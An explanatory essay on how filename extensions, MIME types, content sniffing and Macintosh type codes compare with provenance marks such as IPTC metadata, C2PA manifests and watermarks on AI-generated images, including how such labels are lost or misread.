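# Filename extensions, MIME types and provenance marks on AI-generated media: how far the comparison holds

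## File types, provenance marks and where each is written

A filename extension is the last part of a file's name, such as the .png in harbour.png, which people and programs take as a sign of the file's type. A MIME type is a short type name, such as image/png, that a mail program or web server sends with a file. Both are declared labels, meaning statements about a file by whoever names, sends or produces it. A receiving program may trust or ignore them. In recent years, camera makers, software companies and AI developers have begun to add another kind of label, called a provenance mark, to pictures, sound and video. Provenance marks are machine-readable signs of where a piece of media came from, and one of their main uses is to declare that an AI system made it.

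People have used type labels since 1961, and in that time they have lost, ignored, changed and misapplied them. Provenance marks are much newer. Whether the history of type labels is a useful guide to provenance marks depends partly on what each label states and partly on where it is written, because a label in a file's name and a label inside the file can go wrong in different ways.

### What a file type is

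A file is a sequence of bytes, and a byte is a number from 0 to 255. This definition is the same whether the file holds a picture or text. *A General-Purpose File System For Secondary Storage*, Daley and Neumann's 1965 design for the Multics operating system, defined a file as "simply an ordered sequence of elements". The file system treated files as "formatless" and left any format to other programs.

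A file's type is a convention for reading its bytes. A program that reads the two bytes 72 and 105 as text shows "Hi", while a program that reads them as brightness values shows two grey dots, one slightly lighter than the other. *Authoritative Metadata*, a finding by Fielding and Jacobs (2013) for the web standards body W3C, gives the example of the digits 324033, which could be an Arkansas licence plate or an old Italian telephone number.

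A program can usually work out the type of a whole file by looking at its bytes, which programmers call content sniffing. The bytes of a PNG image, for example, make sense as almost nothing else. But a type label also conveys how the sender would like the recipient to treat the data, as Fielding and Jacobs point out, and sniffing cannot recover that. A web author might send an HTML file as text/html so that the browser lays out the page, and send the same bytes from another address as text/plain so that readers see the code.

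### How type labels arose

Histories of filename extensions usually start with the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which let several people at MIT use one IBM mainframe at the same time through typewriters. *The Compatible Time-Sharing System* (Crisman, 1966), the programmer's manual, dates the system's first demonstration to November 1961. The early version had no disk. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) describes how it stored each user's files on a private magnetic tape as images of punched cards, with title cards that gave a name and a class. Typing the command "mad" followed by "alpha" ran the compiler for the MAD programming language on the file "alpha,mad", and the compiler wrote its output to a new file, "alpha,bss". The user did not type the class, because the command supplied it.

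By the time of Crisman's manual, the files had moved to disk, and every file needed a primary and a secondary name of up to six characters each. Programmers could choose the primary name more or less freely, but the secondary name was often fixed. A MAD program, for example, had to have the secondary name MAD. The secondary name identified the right file for the compiler and distinguished files that shared a primary name, such as a program's source and its compiled form.

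The idea of putting a file's type in its name seems to come from CTSS, but it is less clear who first put a dot between the two parts, and most of the evidence is recollection. When viggo (2023) asked about it on the Retrocomputing site of Stack Exchange, one well-supported answer credited the operating system of the PDP-6, a computer first delivered by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1964. That system's documentation used both the dot and the term "filename extension", and the answer assumed that its builders knew CTSS. D'Oliveiro (1992), in *Dots in filenames?*, had asked much the same question on Usenet three decades earlier and got a competing account. A programmer from the engineering firm BBN remembered using the convention in 1964 on an older DEC machine, the PDP-1, and doubted that BBN had invented it. Tom Van Vleck, who had worked on Multics, replied that Multics used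 the dot in 1966 and had taken the idea of a type in the name from CTSS.

The convention passed from DEC to CP/M, an operating system for early microcomputers, and then to MS-DOS. The limit of eight characters for the name and three for the extension came the same way. Raymond Chen (2009), in *Why does MS-DOS use 8.3 filenames*, calls it a holdover from CP/M and says he does not know why CP/M had it. These systems store the extension in a separate field of the disk directory. They do not store the dot, but add it when displaying a name and remove it when a user types one.

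Unix has no such field. A filename is a single string, and the dot is an ordinary character in it. A C source file must end in .c, but one reply to D'Oliveiro noted that the compiler imposes this rule, not the operating system. BBN engineers had planned something similar for their PDP-10 system. In their 1969 design memo, *Ten-Sys File Structures*, a suffix such as .MAC would identify a file's type, but the directory lookup would not treat it specially.

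Extensions have also come to control more of what happens when a user opens a file. According to *The Perils of File Typing* (2020), a short history of the subject, most extensions under MS-DOS helped the user, who still had to choose a program and load the file into it. A few, such as .EXE and .BAT, had a special meaning for the system. Windows 95 then let each program register the extensions it could handle. Opening a file started the program registered for its extension, so changing the extension could change which program ran.

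Unix had no field for a file's type, so its users came to rely on the file's bytes. Many formats begin with a file signature, or magic number, which is a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies the format. Every PNG image starts with the eight bytes 137, 80, 78, 71, 13, 10, 26 and 10, of which the second to fourth are the letters "PNG". The Unix command "file" compares a file's contents with a list of such sequences and prints the likely type, regardless of the file's name. Signatures don't identify every format. Plain text has none, and a Word document is a ZIP archive, so it starts with the same bytes as any other ZIP archive.

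Email needed another way to identify file types, because the recipient's machine might use different filename conventions from the sender's, or none. Internet mail had been built for plain text. In 1992 its engineers published the Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (MIME), which let a message carry images, sound and other data, with a type name for each part. The web later adopted these names. When a server sends a page or picture to a browser, it writes the MIME type in the Content-Type header, one of the lines of text at the start of the reply. A public registry links each registered name to a format specification.

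However, few operating systems store a MIME type with the file. *The Perils of File Typing* notes that software nearly always derives it from the extension or the signature. A typical web server uses the extension, so it will probably send a PNG image uploaded as harbour.txt with the type text/plain. The extension and the MIME type then agree but are both wrong, which is why agreement between labels is weak evidence when a program has derived one from the other.

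### Marks of origin

Suppose somebody uses an AI image generator to make harbour.png, a picture of a harbour, and the company running the generator adds every kind of mark it can. There would be at least three kinds.

The simplest provenance mark is a line of metadata. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body, maintains a set of fields for facts about a picture, such as its caption, creator and copyright holder. One of them, Digital Source Type, takes its value from a fixed list. A photograph straight from a digital camera has the value "digitalCapture", and a picture from a generative model has "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The field is ordinary text that anyone with a metadata editor can rewrite. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, classes IPTC metadata as non-secure for this reason,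 along with the Exif data that cameras write into photographs.

A C2PA manifest makes the same sort of statement in a form that shows tampering. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft helped to found, and users see its manifests under the name Content Credentials. A manifest is a block of metadata on how the file came about and what edits it has been through. It can include the very same IPTC value, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Two cryptographic devices protect it:

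- A hash, which is a short number computed from the file's bytes, ties the manifest to those bytes. If anyone alters the picture, the number no longer matches. This is the hard binding.
- A digital signature covers the manifest. If anyone alters a statement in it, the signature no longer verifies.

A camera can write a manifest at capture, a generator can write one with its output, and an owner can add one to a picture years later. In every case, a valid manifest identifies a signer, and the recipient has to decide how far to trust that signer. Young and colleagues stress that a valid manifest does not prove that the content is true.

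The generator's third mark is a watermark, a signal hidden in an image's pixels or a recording's sound. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed for the output of Google's generators, is a well-known example. To mark an image, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a matching detector can later read the pattern. A watermark has to be robust to be of much use as a mark of AI origin, meaning that it survives at least some slight changes to the picture. Designers can also make fragile watermarks, which such changes destroy.

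Some watermarks hold little more than an identification number, used to look up a fuller record in a database. Such a watermark can serve as a soft binding, meaning that if the manifest is missing, the number in the pixels is enough to find a stored copy of it. Young and colleagues favour pairing a signed manifest with a watermark in this way. A perceptual fingerprint can do the same job without marking the file. It is a number computed from how the picture looks, so a slightly altered copy gives a similar number, and a company with a list of these numbers can search it for a match.

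### Three places for a label

Fielding and Jacobs sort metadata by where it is found: in an external reference (a name or link that points to the data), in a container around the data (such as the headers of a web message), or embedded in the data itself. They give examples of each from the web and observe that the data's type is so useful that designers have put it in many places at once.

A filename extension is stored in the directory, outside the file it describes. In Daley and Neumann's design, a directory is itself a file containing a list of entries, each with a name and a pointer. Two entries can point to the same file under different names, so the same bytes could be harbour.png for one user and harbour.txt for another. Renaming a file changes the directory, not the file. A MIME type in a Content-Type header belongs to the message that contains the data, while a signature belongs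 to the data itself.

Provenance marks can be written in different parts of a PNG file, because the file is itself a container. It starts with an eight-byte signature, followed by a series of blocks called chunks, each with a four-letter name. The chunks named IDAT hold the compressed pixels. A text chunk can hold the Digital Source Type, and a chunk named caBX holds the C2PA manifest. A program that only has to display the image decodes the pixels and can skip the text and caBX chunks. The manifest is in the file but outside the picture, and the watermark is the only label on harbour.png that is in the picture itself.

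| Label on harbour.png | What it looks like | What it concerns | Relative to the file | Relative to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filename extension | .png | type | outside | outside |
| MIME type | Content-Type: image/png | type | in a container (the message) | in an outer container |
| File signature | 137 80 78 71 13 10 26 10 | type | embedded | in a container (the file) |
| Digital Source Type | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | origin | embedded | in a container (the file) |
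| C2PA manifest | signed block of statements | origin and edits | embedded | in a container (the file) |
| Watermark | faint pattern across the pixels | origin | embedded | embedded |

The two right-hand columns differ because "the data" means different things to different programs. A web server handles whole files and passes along whatever is in them. An image editor opens the file, takes out the pixels, and writes a new file when the user saves. For the editor, a manifest is as much a part of the wrapping as a Content-Type header is for the server. (Nor does a manifest have to travel with the picture. A company can keep it in an online store and leave a link or a watermark to lead there, in which case the manifest is outside by either measure.)

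Where a label is written also affects who can write it. Anyone who saves a copy can choose its name, and anyone who links to a picture can describe it. Fielding and Jacobs remark that links usually come from third parties, neither the owner of the material nor its user. The sender, or the sender's server, writes the header. The producer's software writes the signature and usually the marks of origin, although a later owner can edit the file and replace most of them. These labels may contradict one another. The W3C finding gives the header priority over the other places, but browsers have not followed this rule.

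A manifest seems vulnerable to the same accidents as other labels stored outside the image data, since a program that discards a block of metadata does so whatever the block contains. But a file's type is easier to recover than its origin. If harbour.png loses its extension and its Content-Type header, the "file" command can still identify it from its bytes, because a file must be structured as a PNG for any PNG program to open it. No format requires a picture to contain evidence of who or what made it, so without its provenance marks, harbour.png is still a valid PNG that might have come from a camera. People also have more reason to hide or invent a file's origin than its type.

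## Which counts when the label and the contents disagree

Suppose a web server sends a browser the file harbour.png, which starts with the PNG signature, with the header "Content-Type: image/jpeg". A browser that obeys the header will try to decode the file as a JPEG and fail, while one that goes by the bytes will display the image. Web engineers argued for more than ten years over which a browser should follow, and in the meantime browsers mostly went by the bytes.

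### The W3C rule and its critics

Fielding and Jacobs argue for the header in a W3C finding first published in 2004. Under their rule, a program must not override the type in a message's header without the user's consent.

The main reason given for following the header over the contents is that a header can convey the sender's intention, which the bytes cannot. Comparing a short string also takes far less work than parsing a document, and parsing may not settle the document's type. Proxies that relay a message can read its header, but they never see a type written into a link on another page.

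Fielding and Jacobs call a mismatch between header and data an error, and they also call it an error to repair one silently. In their example, Stuart misconfigures his server so that it sends an HTML page as text/plain. Janet's browser shows her the raw code, while Tim's browser detects the HTML and displays the page without telling him about the mismatch. Fielding and Jacobs fault Tim's browser rather than Janet's, even though Tim's seems better, because a browser like his would have hidden the mistake from Stuart. If Stuart had tested his page in a browser like Janet's, he would have seen the mistake and fixed it before anyone else came across it. In a second example, Stuart publishes a malicious script as plain text so that people can study it, but Tim's browser recognises it as a script and runs it.

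The finding suggested that a browser could display a small "bug" button when it found a mismatch, to let the site's owner inspect the error. It also advised server makers not to ship servers with a default type, because HTTP, the web's protocol, allowed a recipient to guess the type of a message that had no Content-Type.

Ian Hickson, who had worked on browsers at Netscape and Opera, thought the rule unworkable. In a 2006 message quoted by Connolly (2007), he described eight years of trying to get browsers to obey the header. When Microsoft asked him for ten bugs to fix in Internet Explorer 7, he listed only content sniffing and supplied nearly a hundred tests for it. After eight years, Mozilla ignored stylesheets with the wrong type on pages that used its standards mode, and Mozilla and Opera did slightly less sniffing of content sent as text/plain. Hickson considered these changes small,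 and argued that any browser that fully obeyed the header would lose its entire market share.

Fielding (2006) called this "total speculation", saying that no browser maker had even tried an option that reported wrong types as errors. Hickson (2006) replied that browser makers had tried, and that he had helped test the results. Users of the beta versions complained that sites such as cnn.com and hotmail.com had stopped working, and the makers brought sniffing back before release. Hickson's account is more credible because it is first-hand and he wanted browsers to obey the header, but he gives no figures. He also seems to be describing browsers that did obey the header, so his account is weaker evidence about the milder proposal to repair the page and show a "bug" button.

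Microsoft's position was much like Hickson's. Connolly quotes Chris Wilson of Microsoft as saying that the company could not change how it treated existing content, so authors who wanted strict treatment would have to opt in. Hickson also pointed out that the W3C's own validator, which checks web pages, sniffed content types.

Mendelsohn (2006), who belonged to the W3C group behind the finding, argued that if browsers always decided from the bytes, every format would have to look different from every other, and the designer of a new one would have to know them all. Browsers could never show a plain text file as plain text if it happened to start like XML. Mendelsohn was willing to let browsers "cheat" for content already on the web, as long as new types started out with correct labels.

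Berjon (2013), also of the W3C, thought the original mistake was keeping the type outside the data. People save files, not HTTP messages, so the header is lost and someone has to work out the type again before sending the file on. A type kept separately will also eventually stop matching the data. When it does, the reader sees the broken page, not the publisher, so receiving programs will always correct errors, and doing so will win them users. Berjon concluded that whatever a program must know to process the data belongs in the payload, meaning the data without the message around it.

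Sheets (2013) objected that the header was part of the message, standard and unambiguous, and blamed sniffing on a "Big Browser Knows Best" attitude. Berjon replied that the problem went well beyond browsers. He had written plenty of tools that ignored MIME types because the types were wrong, and gave the example of JSON, a data format that typically arrived labelled as text/html.

Berjon's remedy works for identifying the format, but it does not replace the sender's intention. It also depends on what counts as the payload, because a C2PA manifest is part of the file but not part of the picture that an image editor keeps.

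In April 2013, two months after this exchange, the W3C group reissued the finding with a single change. It kept the rule but added a notice above the abstract acknowledging that the finding's requirements for the Content-Type header "are not respected by user agents and specifications". (User agents are browsers and other programs that act for a user.)

### Uploads that turn into web pages

The finding's example of the malicious script resembled a real problem. An HTML page can contain scripts, which the browser runs with the authority of the site that sent them. A script from a webmail site, for example, can read the user's mail. Sites that accept uploads therefore tend to refuse HTML and allow pictures and documents, which seem harmless. That precaution fails if the browser treats a picture as HTML, because an attacker's script can then run as though the site had written it. This is a form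 of cross-site scripting.

Internet Explorer was especially exposed. According to *Internet Explorer facilitates Cross Site Scripting* (2007), it guessed a file's type and ignored the declared one, and it treated nearly any file with some HTML tags in its first few hundred bytes as HTML. In one of the article's tests, it ran a script placed in the comment field of a PNG image.

Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song systematically studied these attacks in 2009. Song describes two of them in *WebBlaze*, a 2010 talk.

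The first involves HotCRP, a system that academic conferences use to collect and review papers. HotCRP accepted a file as PostScript, a format for printed documents, if it began with the five characters "%!PS-". Internet Explorer 7 took the tag "<script" as a sign of HTML. An author could submit a file with a normal PostScript opening and a script in the next line, where the name of the creating program usually goes. HotCRP would accept the file as a paper, but if a logged-in reviewer opened it in Internet Explorer 7, the script would run and could submit a glowing review.

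The second attack needed more care because Internet Explorer 7 checked for GIF images before it checked for HTML. Wikipedia accepted any file that began with "GIF8" as a GIF, but Internet Explorer also checked the fifth character and recognised only "GIF87" and "GIF89", the format's two versions. A file that began with "GIF88", followed by a script, would therefore pass Wikipedia's check and fail the browser's GIF check. The browser would then find the script and treat the file as HTML. Unlike a disguised email attachment, the file did not have to mislead a person.

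To find such cases automatically, the researchers extracted the sniffing rules of Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1 from the compiled programs. They then used a solver, which searches for inputs that meet a set of conditions, to look for files that a site's filter would accept and a browser would read as HTML. With the Unix "file" command or its PHP equivalent as the filter, they found attacks on seven file types, including PNG images and MPEG video. So a site could inspect the bytes of every upload, send the type it found, and still expose its users to attack.

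One defence was for browsers to stop sniffing. Song's objection is that this would break about 1% of responses, and that users would blame the browser. When a page works in Internet Explorer and fails in Firefox, as the slide puts it, that is "Firefox's problem". The researchers proposed two rules for sniffing safely instead:

- **No gain in privilege.** If the declared type cannot run scripts, the browser must never change it to a type that can.
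- **No shared beginnings.** No other format's signature may begin the same way as a signature for HTML. If HTML tags count only at the start of a file, then a file that starts as a GIF cannot also start as HTML, and a site that has checked for the one has ruled out the other.

Chrome adopted both rules. Internet Explorer 8 adopted them in part and stopped treating images as HTML. Three years later, Barth (2012) was still responding to a report of a security hole in Gmail that depended on Internet Explorer's sniffing. Barth wrote that Microsoft could avoid all such holes by implementing the published standard.

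### A PNG labelled as a JPEG, step by step

That standard is WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*. WHATWG is a standards group run by Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft, and it credits the algorithm to the work of Barth, Caballero and Song. Suppose a user opens harbour.png in a browser tab, and the server sends it as image/jpeg. A browser that follows the standard does this:

1. It takes the declared type, image/jpeg, from the last Content-Type header in the response. It ignores the ".png" in the address, because the standard considers extensions unreliable and easy to fake.
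2. It compares the header with four exact strings, all beginning "text/plain", that an old server bug can produce. There is no match.
3. It reads the start of the file, normally the first 1,445 bytes.
4. It checks whether the declared type is HTML or XML, in which case it would accept the label and stop. It also checks whether the type is missing or "unknown", in which case it would guess from scratch. Neither is true here.
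5. It checks whether the server has told it not to sniff. If so, it would accept image/jpeg and stop. Assume that the server has not.
6. Because image/jpeg is an image type that the browser supports, it compares the file's first bytes with a table of image signatures. The rows for icons, BMP, GIF and WebP do not match. The row for PNG does.
7. It sets the type to image/png and displays the harbour.

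If no row had matched, the browser would have kept the declared type. A page of HTML labelled image/jpeg therefore stays image/jpeg and appears as a broken picture. This follows the first of the two safety rules, since the table in step 6 contains only image formats that cannot run scripts. (SVG images can run scripts, but SVG is a kind of XML, so the browser accepts the label at step 4.) The "GIF88" file, labelled image/gif, would also be harmless, because it matches no row and stays an image that the browser cannot decode.

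For a picture embedded in a page, the standard has a shorter procedure that omits step 5 and goes almost straight to the signature table. The procedure uses the label only to identify the file as an image, so it treats a PNG the same way whether the label is image/png, image/jpeg or image/gif.

The four strings in step 2 matter for the other mislabelled file in this story, the copy of the picture that somebody uploaded as harbour.txt and the server sent as text/plain. A browser would normally accept that label and display gibberish. But some older installations of Apache, a widely used web server, have a bug that makes them send text/plain with files whose type they do not recognise, so their label is poor evidence that a file is text. When a header exactly matches one of the four strings, the browser looks for bytes that do not belong in ordinary text. The PNG signature contains one, the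 byte 26, so the browser sets the type to application/octet-stream, the general name for binary data, and will usually offer to save the file.

The match has to be exact. The list includes "text/plain; charset=UTF-8" but not the same string with "utf-8" in lower case, so if a server sends the lower-case version, the browser obeys the label under the standard, even if the file then displays as gibberish.

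An earlier draft of the algorithm, *Media Type Sniffing* (2011), was written for the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. It had browsers check binary data in a supposed text file against the signatures of safe formats, so a browser following it would have displayed the harbour image. The draft also warned browser makers not to sniff at all if they could avoid it.

A browser has more freedom to guess a file's type when the label is missing than when it is wrong. Without a label, it may treat the file as HTML unless the server has forbidden sniffing. *Don't Sniff the MIME*, a talk by the security researcher Hanno Böck, shows how this could still go wrong with WordPress, a popular program for running websites. WordPress let authors upload videos with the extension .3g2, which was absent from the list that Debian and Ubuntu servers use to turn extensions into MIME types. The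 server had no type to send, so an HTML file with a .3g2 name could reach the browser unlabelled and run as a web page. Fielding and Jacobs had advised servers to send no type when they did not know it, but added that recipients should guess only among types that were safe in the context. The .3g2 case depends on browsers guessing more widely than that.

### How often labels are wrong

The best-known figure comes from Barth (2009), who told a standards mailing list that browsers had to sniff about 1% of HTTP responses to process them correctly. The data came from Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics, so it covered private networks as well as the public web and gave popular files more weight. The figure excluded everything sent as text/plain. This avoided counting HTML that authors had deliberately sent as text, but it must also have excluded files affected by the Apache bug,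 so the true rate may have been higher.

A page can easily draw on a hundred files. At an error rate of one per cent, such a page would contain one error on average if errors were spread evenly, which makes it more plausible that strict beta versions broke major sites.

Stanford's *Content Sniffing Data* (2008) gives some idea of what the mislabelled files were. About 97% of the file signatures that Chrome's sniffer found belonged to JPEG, GIF or PNG images. The sniffer ran only when the declared type was missing, vague or one of a few text and XML types, so the typical find was an image with no label or with one that did not identify it as an image. A PNG sent as image/jpeg would not appear in these figures, because that label did not trigger the sniffer.

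Some servers set the MIME type to whatever the browser asked for, regardless of what the file contains. *Automated generation of web server fingerprints* (2013) found 208 of the 100,000 most popular sites doing this. When a browser requested an HTML page as a stylesheet, they labeled it a stylesheet. Browsers had been relying on that label to stop one site from loading another's private pages as stylesheets and reading parts of them.

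Apache Tika is an open-source program that identifies files and extracts their text. *Actual file extensions vs. "Detected extensions"*, a table from a test of Tika, counts about 9,300 stored files whose extension differed from the one Tika would have given them. The three most common pairs of actual and detected extensions make up more than half of these files.

| Extension | Tika's choice | Files | How they differ |
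|---|---|---|---|
| .csv | .txt | 1,933 | a table of values, stored as plain text |
| .gz | .tgz | 1,567 | a compressed file that holds an archive |
| .html | .xhtml | 1,443 | a stricter form of HTML |
| .txt | .eml | 457 | a saved email, which is also text |
| .html | .jpg | 13 | a picture with a web page's extension |

Most of the mismatches are near-synonyms. In the .csv row, the extension is the more informative of the two, since the file is text and the extension also shows that the text is a table. Mismatches that would cause a program that trusted the name to fail, such as the 13 pictures named .html, are rare. The table does not give the total number of files tested, so an error rate cannot be calculated from it.

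### Whether tolerance keeps labels wrong

A program that repairs wrong labels removes the incentive to correct them. Stuart has no reason to fix a page that looks right to him. Fielding added in 2007 that some of the damage is invisible. Content management systems use the MIME type for indexing and workflow, and when it is wrong they keep running but "simply lose functionality", because nobody has told the author about the error.

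This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. By 2009 browsers had been sniffing for years, and about 99% of responses still did not need it. Incentives may have had little to do with that, because a typical server derives the type from the extension, so the label is right without anyone having to care. There is also no measurement from before and after browsers became tolerant. Barth had no data to compare when another engineer asked him whether servers were misconfigured less often than ten years earlier.

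The instruction in step 5 provides the closest thing to a test of whether incentives determine how accurate labels are. Microsoft introduced it in 2008 for Internet Explorer 8, as Hemsley (2012) recounts in a request to add it to the sniffing standard. When a server sends the header "X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff", the browser is supposed to accept the declared type without checking it against the contents. This is the opt-in that Microsoft had wanted. A site that uses it can no longer rely on the browser to correct wrong labels, so if incentives were decisive, its labels should be more accurate than average.

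Barth (2009) remarked that responses with "nosniff" were 50% more likely than other responses to have a missing or incorrect Content-Type. Barth made the remark in a single sentence and gave no method. Only about 0.1% of pages used "nosniff" at the time, and Google or Microsoft owned about half of those, so the two companies' habits could have produced the result. Sites also have the most reason to forbid sniffing on user-uploaded files, whose types they may know least about.

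Another possibility is that wrong labels did these sites little harm, because many browsers went on repairing them. Browsers still enforced labels unevenly a decade later. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Content Inclusion in Web Browsers* (2020) describes a test in which a page tried to load an HTML file as a stylesheet, although the server had sent "nosniff". In the compatibility mode that browsers keep for old pages, only Firefox, Internet Explorer and Edge refused the file. Hickson had predicted something like this in 2006, when he argued that any new mechanism would face the same market pressure as the old one.

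The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that tolerance is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. The failed beta versions and Microsoft's refusal to change how it treated existing pages both point to this. Browser makers did accept limits on sniffing where a wrong guess could let an attacker in. They had their own reason to do so, whereas correct labels mainly benefited other people.

A missing provenance mark is harder to notice than a wrong MIME type. A wrong MIME type sometimes breaks a page, and then somebody complains. A picture that has lost its manifest looks exactly like one that still has it, and the browser cannot sniff the picture's origin, so it can neither repair the loss nor report a mismatch. The owner of a photo site that discarded every manifest on upload could test the site in any ordinary browser and find nothing wrong.

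## Labels lost in copying and uploading

From 1984 until the 2000s, Apple's Macintosh computers had file type labels that were more informative than filename extensions. The labels worked well as long as files stayed on a Macintosh. Other systems had nowhere to store the labels, so copying files to them unintentionally removed the labels. Photo metadata and C2PA manifests are now lost from pictures in a similar way, though at a different step.

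### The Macintosh's type and creator codes

A Macintosh file had two codes of four characters each. The type code gave the format, such as TEXT for plain text, and the creator code gave the program that should open the file. John Gruber (2009), who writes about Apple, attributes the codes' short length to the first Macintosh's 128 kilobytes of memory and 400-kilobyte floppy disks. Unlike an extension, the creator code let two files in the same format open in different programs. Gruber wanted HTML files he downloaded to open in a browser and those he wrote himself to open in a text editor, and creator codes made this automatic.

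The Macintosh kept the codes in the disk's catalogue, separate from the file's name and contents, so a user could rename a file without affecting its type. The contents were split into a data fork, which held the text or picture itself, and a resource fork, which held extras such as icons. Faltstrom, Crocker and Fair (1994) explain in *MIME Encapsulation of Macintosh Files* that usually only the data fork meant anything on another kind of computer, so a Macintosh user sending data to a PC owner would send only that fork. The codes were not sent, so if the PC owner sent the file back, it returned without them.

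Vintage Mac Museum's *Macintosh Type and Creator Codes* describes a batch of old compositions, made with a music program called Performer, that the museum had to convert for a modern computer. The files had lost their type and creator codes over years of copying, and an old Macintosh showed them as blank, unknown documents. To repair them, the restorer saved a new file in Performer, read its codes (PERF and MOUP) with an editing program, and typed the same codes into each old file. The compositions then opened normally.

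Restoring the lost type codes was tedious but certain to work, because every Performer document has the same code, which could be copied from any intact file. Records of origin differ from picture to picture, so an intact manifest on one photograph can't be used to restore the manifest of another.

### Wrappers, and Apple's move to extensions

To send a complete file, a Macintosh user had to wrap it in a format such as MacBinary, which combined both forks into a single stream of bytes that an ordinary web server could hold. Programs such as BinHex and StuffIt did a similar job, but the recipient needed software to unwrap the result.

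AppleDouble, the format that Faltstrom and colleagues preferred for email, avoided this by splitting each file in two. One file was the plain data fork, and the other held the resource fork and the Finder's information, including the codes. An email carried them as two parts, with a normal MIME type such as image/gif on the data, so a PC user could take the picture and ignore the other part, while a Macintosh put the two back together. Apple also gave the second file its own signature, modelled on Unix magic numbers.

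But two files can become separated. *The Challenges of Integrating the Unix and Mac OS Environments* (Sanchez, 2000) describes Unix file servers that stored each Macintosh document as a pair of files. Unix users moved the data file and left its partner in the old folder, where it was effectively lost.

Sanchez was an Apple engineer working on Mac OS X, which put the Macintosh's interface on top of a version of Unix. The standard Unix copying command, "cp", copied the data fork and dropped the resource fork, and backup programs could do the same. One proposal was to have the system present every two-part file to Unix programs in a combined AppleDouble form, so that "cp" would copy everything. A programmer who opened a source file in a text editor would then have found encoding data mixed in with the code, and Apple rejected the idea. Unix programs instead got the data fork by default and had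 to add a special ending to the file's path to get the rest, which existing programs did not do. Sanchez was writing about the resource fork, but the codes had the same weakness, since a program written to copy only a file's name and contents would leave them behind.

Apple responded by relying less on anything outside the name and the data fork. Its *Mac OS X 10.1 File Name Extension Guidelines* (2001), a notice to developers, introduced extensions with the stated aims of compatibility with other operating systems and with files exchanged over the internet. Two months later, Apple's *Mac OS X Programming Guidelines* (2001) included sections headed "Avoid using resource forks" and "Use file extensions".

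In May 2001 Fritz Anderson complained on an Apple mailing list that the team behind Cocoa, one of Mac OS X's programming toolkits, kept admitting that filenames were a bad place to store a file's type. He quoted the team's argument for using extensions anyway, which was that they were "web-friendly and cross-platform". That autumn ATPM, a Macintosh magazine, reported wide criticism of the switch to extensions and noted that disk images were almost the only way to archive files with their Macintosh metadata intact.

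Mac OS X continued to support the codes alongside extensions for some years, but its 2009 version, Snow Leopard, ignored creator codes when choosing a program to open a file. Gruber pointed out that Apple had not replaced them. A user could still assign a program to a single file by hand, but developers had no supported way to do it for them.

### Why photographs lose their metadata

Metadata inside a photograph is safer than a Macintosh code when the file is copied to another computer, because it is part of the file's bytes and is copied with them. It can be lost when a program makes a new file from the picture.

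Websites routinely resize uploaded images, because a phone needs a smaller image than a desktop screen and a list of articles needs thumbnails. The software decodes the upload into a grid of pixels, scales the grid, and encodes the result as a new file. The caption, copyright notice and photographer's name are not in the grid, so the new file lacks them unless the software copies them separately.

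IPTC (2016) tested 15 social media sites, repeating a survey from 2013. Its testers uploaded pictures with embedded metadata, checked what the sites displayed, and downloaded the pictures again in various sizes. Ten of the sites removed at least some of the metadata from downloaded images, and only Behance, a site for showing creative work, did well at both keeping and displaying it. In some cases the metadata survived at the original size but was lost when the site rescaled the picture. Michael Steidl, who then ran IPTC, suggested that the sites' own testers might not know that their software was removing metadata. The results are ten years old, so they are weak evidence of how any of these sites behaves now. But the pattern looks more like an accident than a policy, because a site that wanted to remove the metadata would have had no reason to leave it in the full-size version.

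Other sites remove metadata deliberately, and privacy is a good reason to. A phone can record the coordinates where it took a picture, so a site that passes on all the metadata of a photo taken at home may reveal the owner's address. News organisations also have sources to protect. According to Selling Stock's *No Credit On 97% Of Images Newspapers Publish Online*, the New York Times defended removing metadata as a matter of confidentiality.

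IPTC campaigns for sites to keep metadata, but its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) advises news publishers to remove any existing C2PA metadata when they publish and sign a new manifest containing only what they are willing to vouch for. IPTC calls this "clean slate stamping". The C2PA standard also lets a publisher delete a single sensitive statement, such as a location, and keep the others, but many tools do not yet support this well.

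File size is a weaker reason to strip metadata than it used to be. Selling Stock traces the practice to the slow connections of the early internet. When Thierry Secretan questioned IT directors at publications that removed all metadata, they admitted there was hardly any technical need for it any more, and the practice seemed to continue mostly out of habit. A few kilobytes of text still matter for a thumbnail of about the same size, and IPTC accepts that sites may want to strip their smaller images.

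### What resizing does to a manifest

Suppose harbour.png reaches a news site with a valid C2PA manifest, and the site needs a version 800 pixels wide.

1. The site's software reads the pixels and skips the caBX chunk, which holds the manifest.
2. It scales the picture down, which replaces every pixel value with a new one.
3. It writes a new PNG file containing the new pixels. By default, the file has no manifest.
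4. If somebody has configured the software to keep metadata, it copies the old manifest into the new file. The signature on the manifest still verifies. But the hash in the hard binding came from the original bytes, so it does not match, and a program that checks the file will report that someone changed the picture after signing.
5. If the site has its own signing tool, it can write a new manifest for the smaller picture, recording the resize and referring back to the original manifest. The label is then both present and valid.

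Many sites stop at step 3. Step 4 may leave the reader no better off, even though it looks more careful, because the check fails in the same way for a harmless resize as for a doctored picture. IPTC therefore tells publishers to sign every size of an image they produce and to configure their systems to keep metadata.

A hard binding therefore makes a manifest more fragile than a plain metadata field. If the software in step 4 had copied the Digital Source Type, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" would be as readable and accurate in the small picture as in the large one. The field is easy to copy because nothing ties it to the bytes, but for the same reason anyone can attach it to the wrong picture. The museum repaired its music files by typing the right values back in, but this would not repair a broken manifest, because only the holder of a suitable signing key can produce a signature that a checking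 program will trust.

C2PA acknowledges in its *Security Considerations* that its technology does not protect against complete removal of a manifest and aims only to make tampering detectable. IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design", because many tools have legitimate reasons to remove it and forcing it to stay could cause compatibility problems.

A site can also read a manifest and then discard it. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on pictures uploaded with valid Content Credentials, and users can click the pin to see who signed the credentials. But the copy LinkedIn displays has no manifest, so a user who saves it cannot check the credentials independently.

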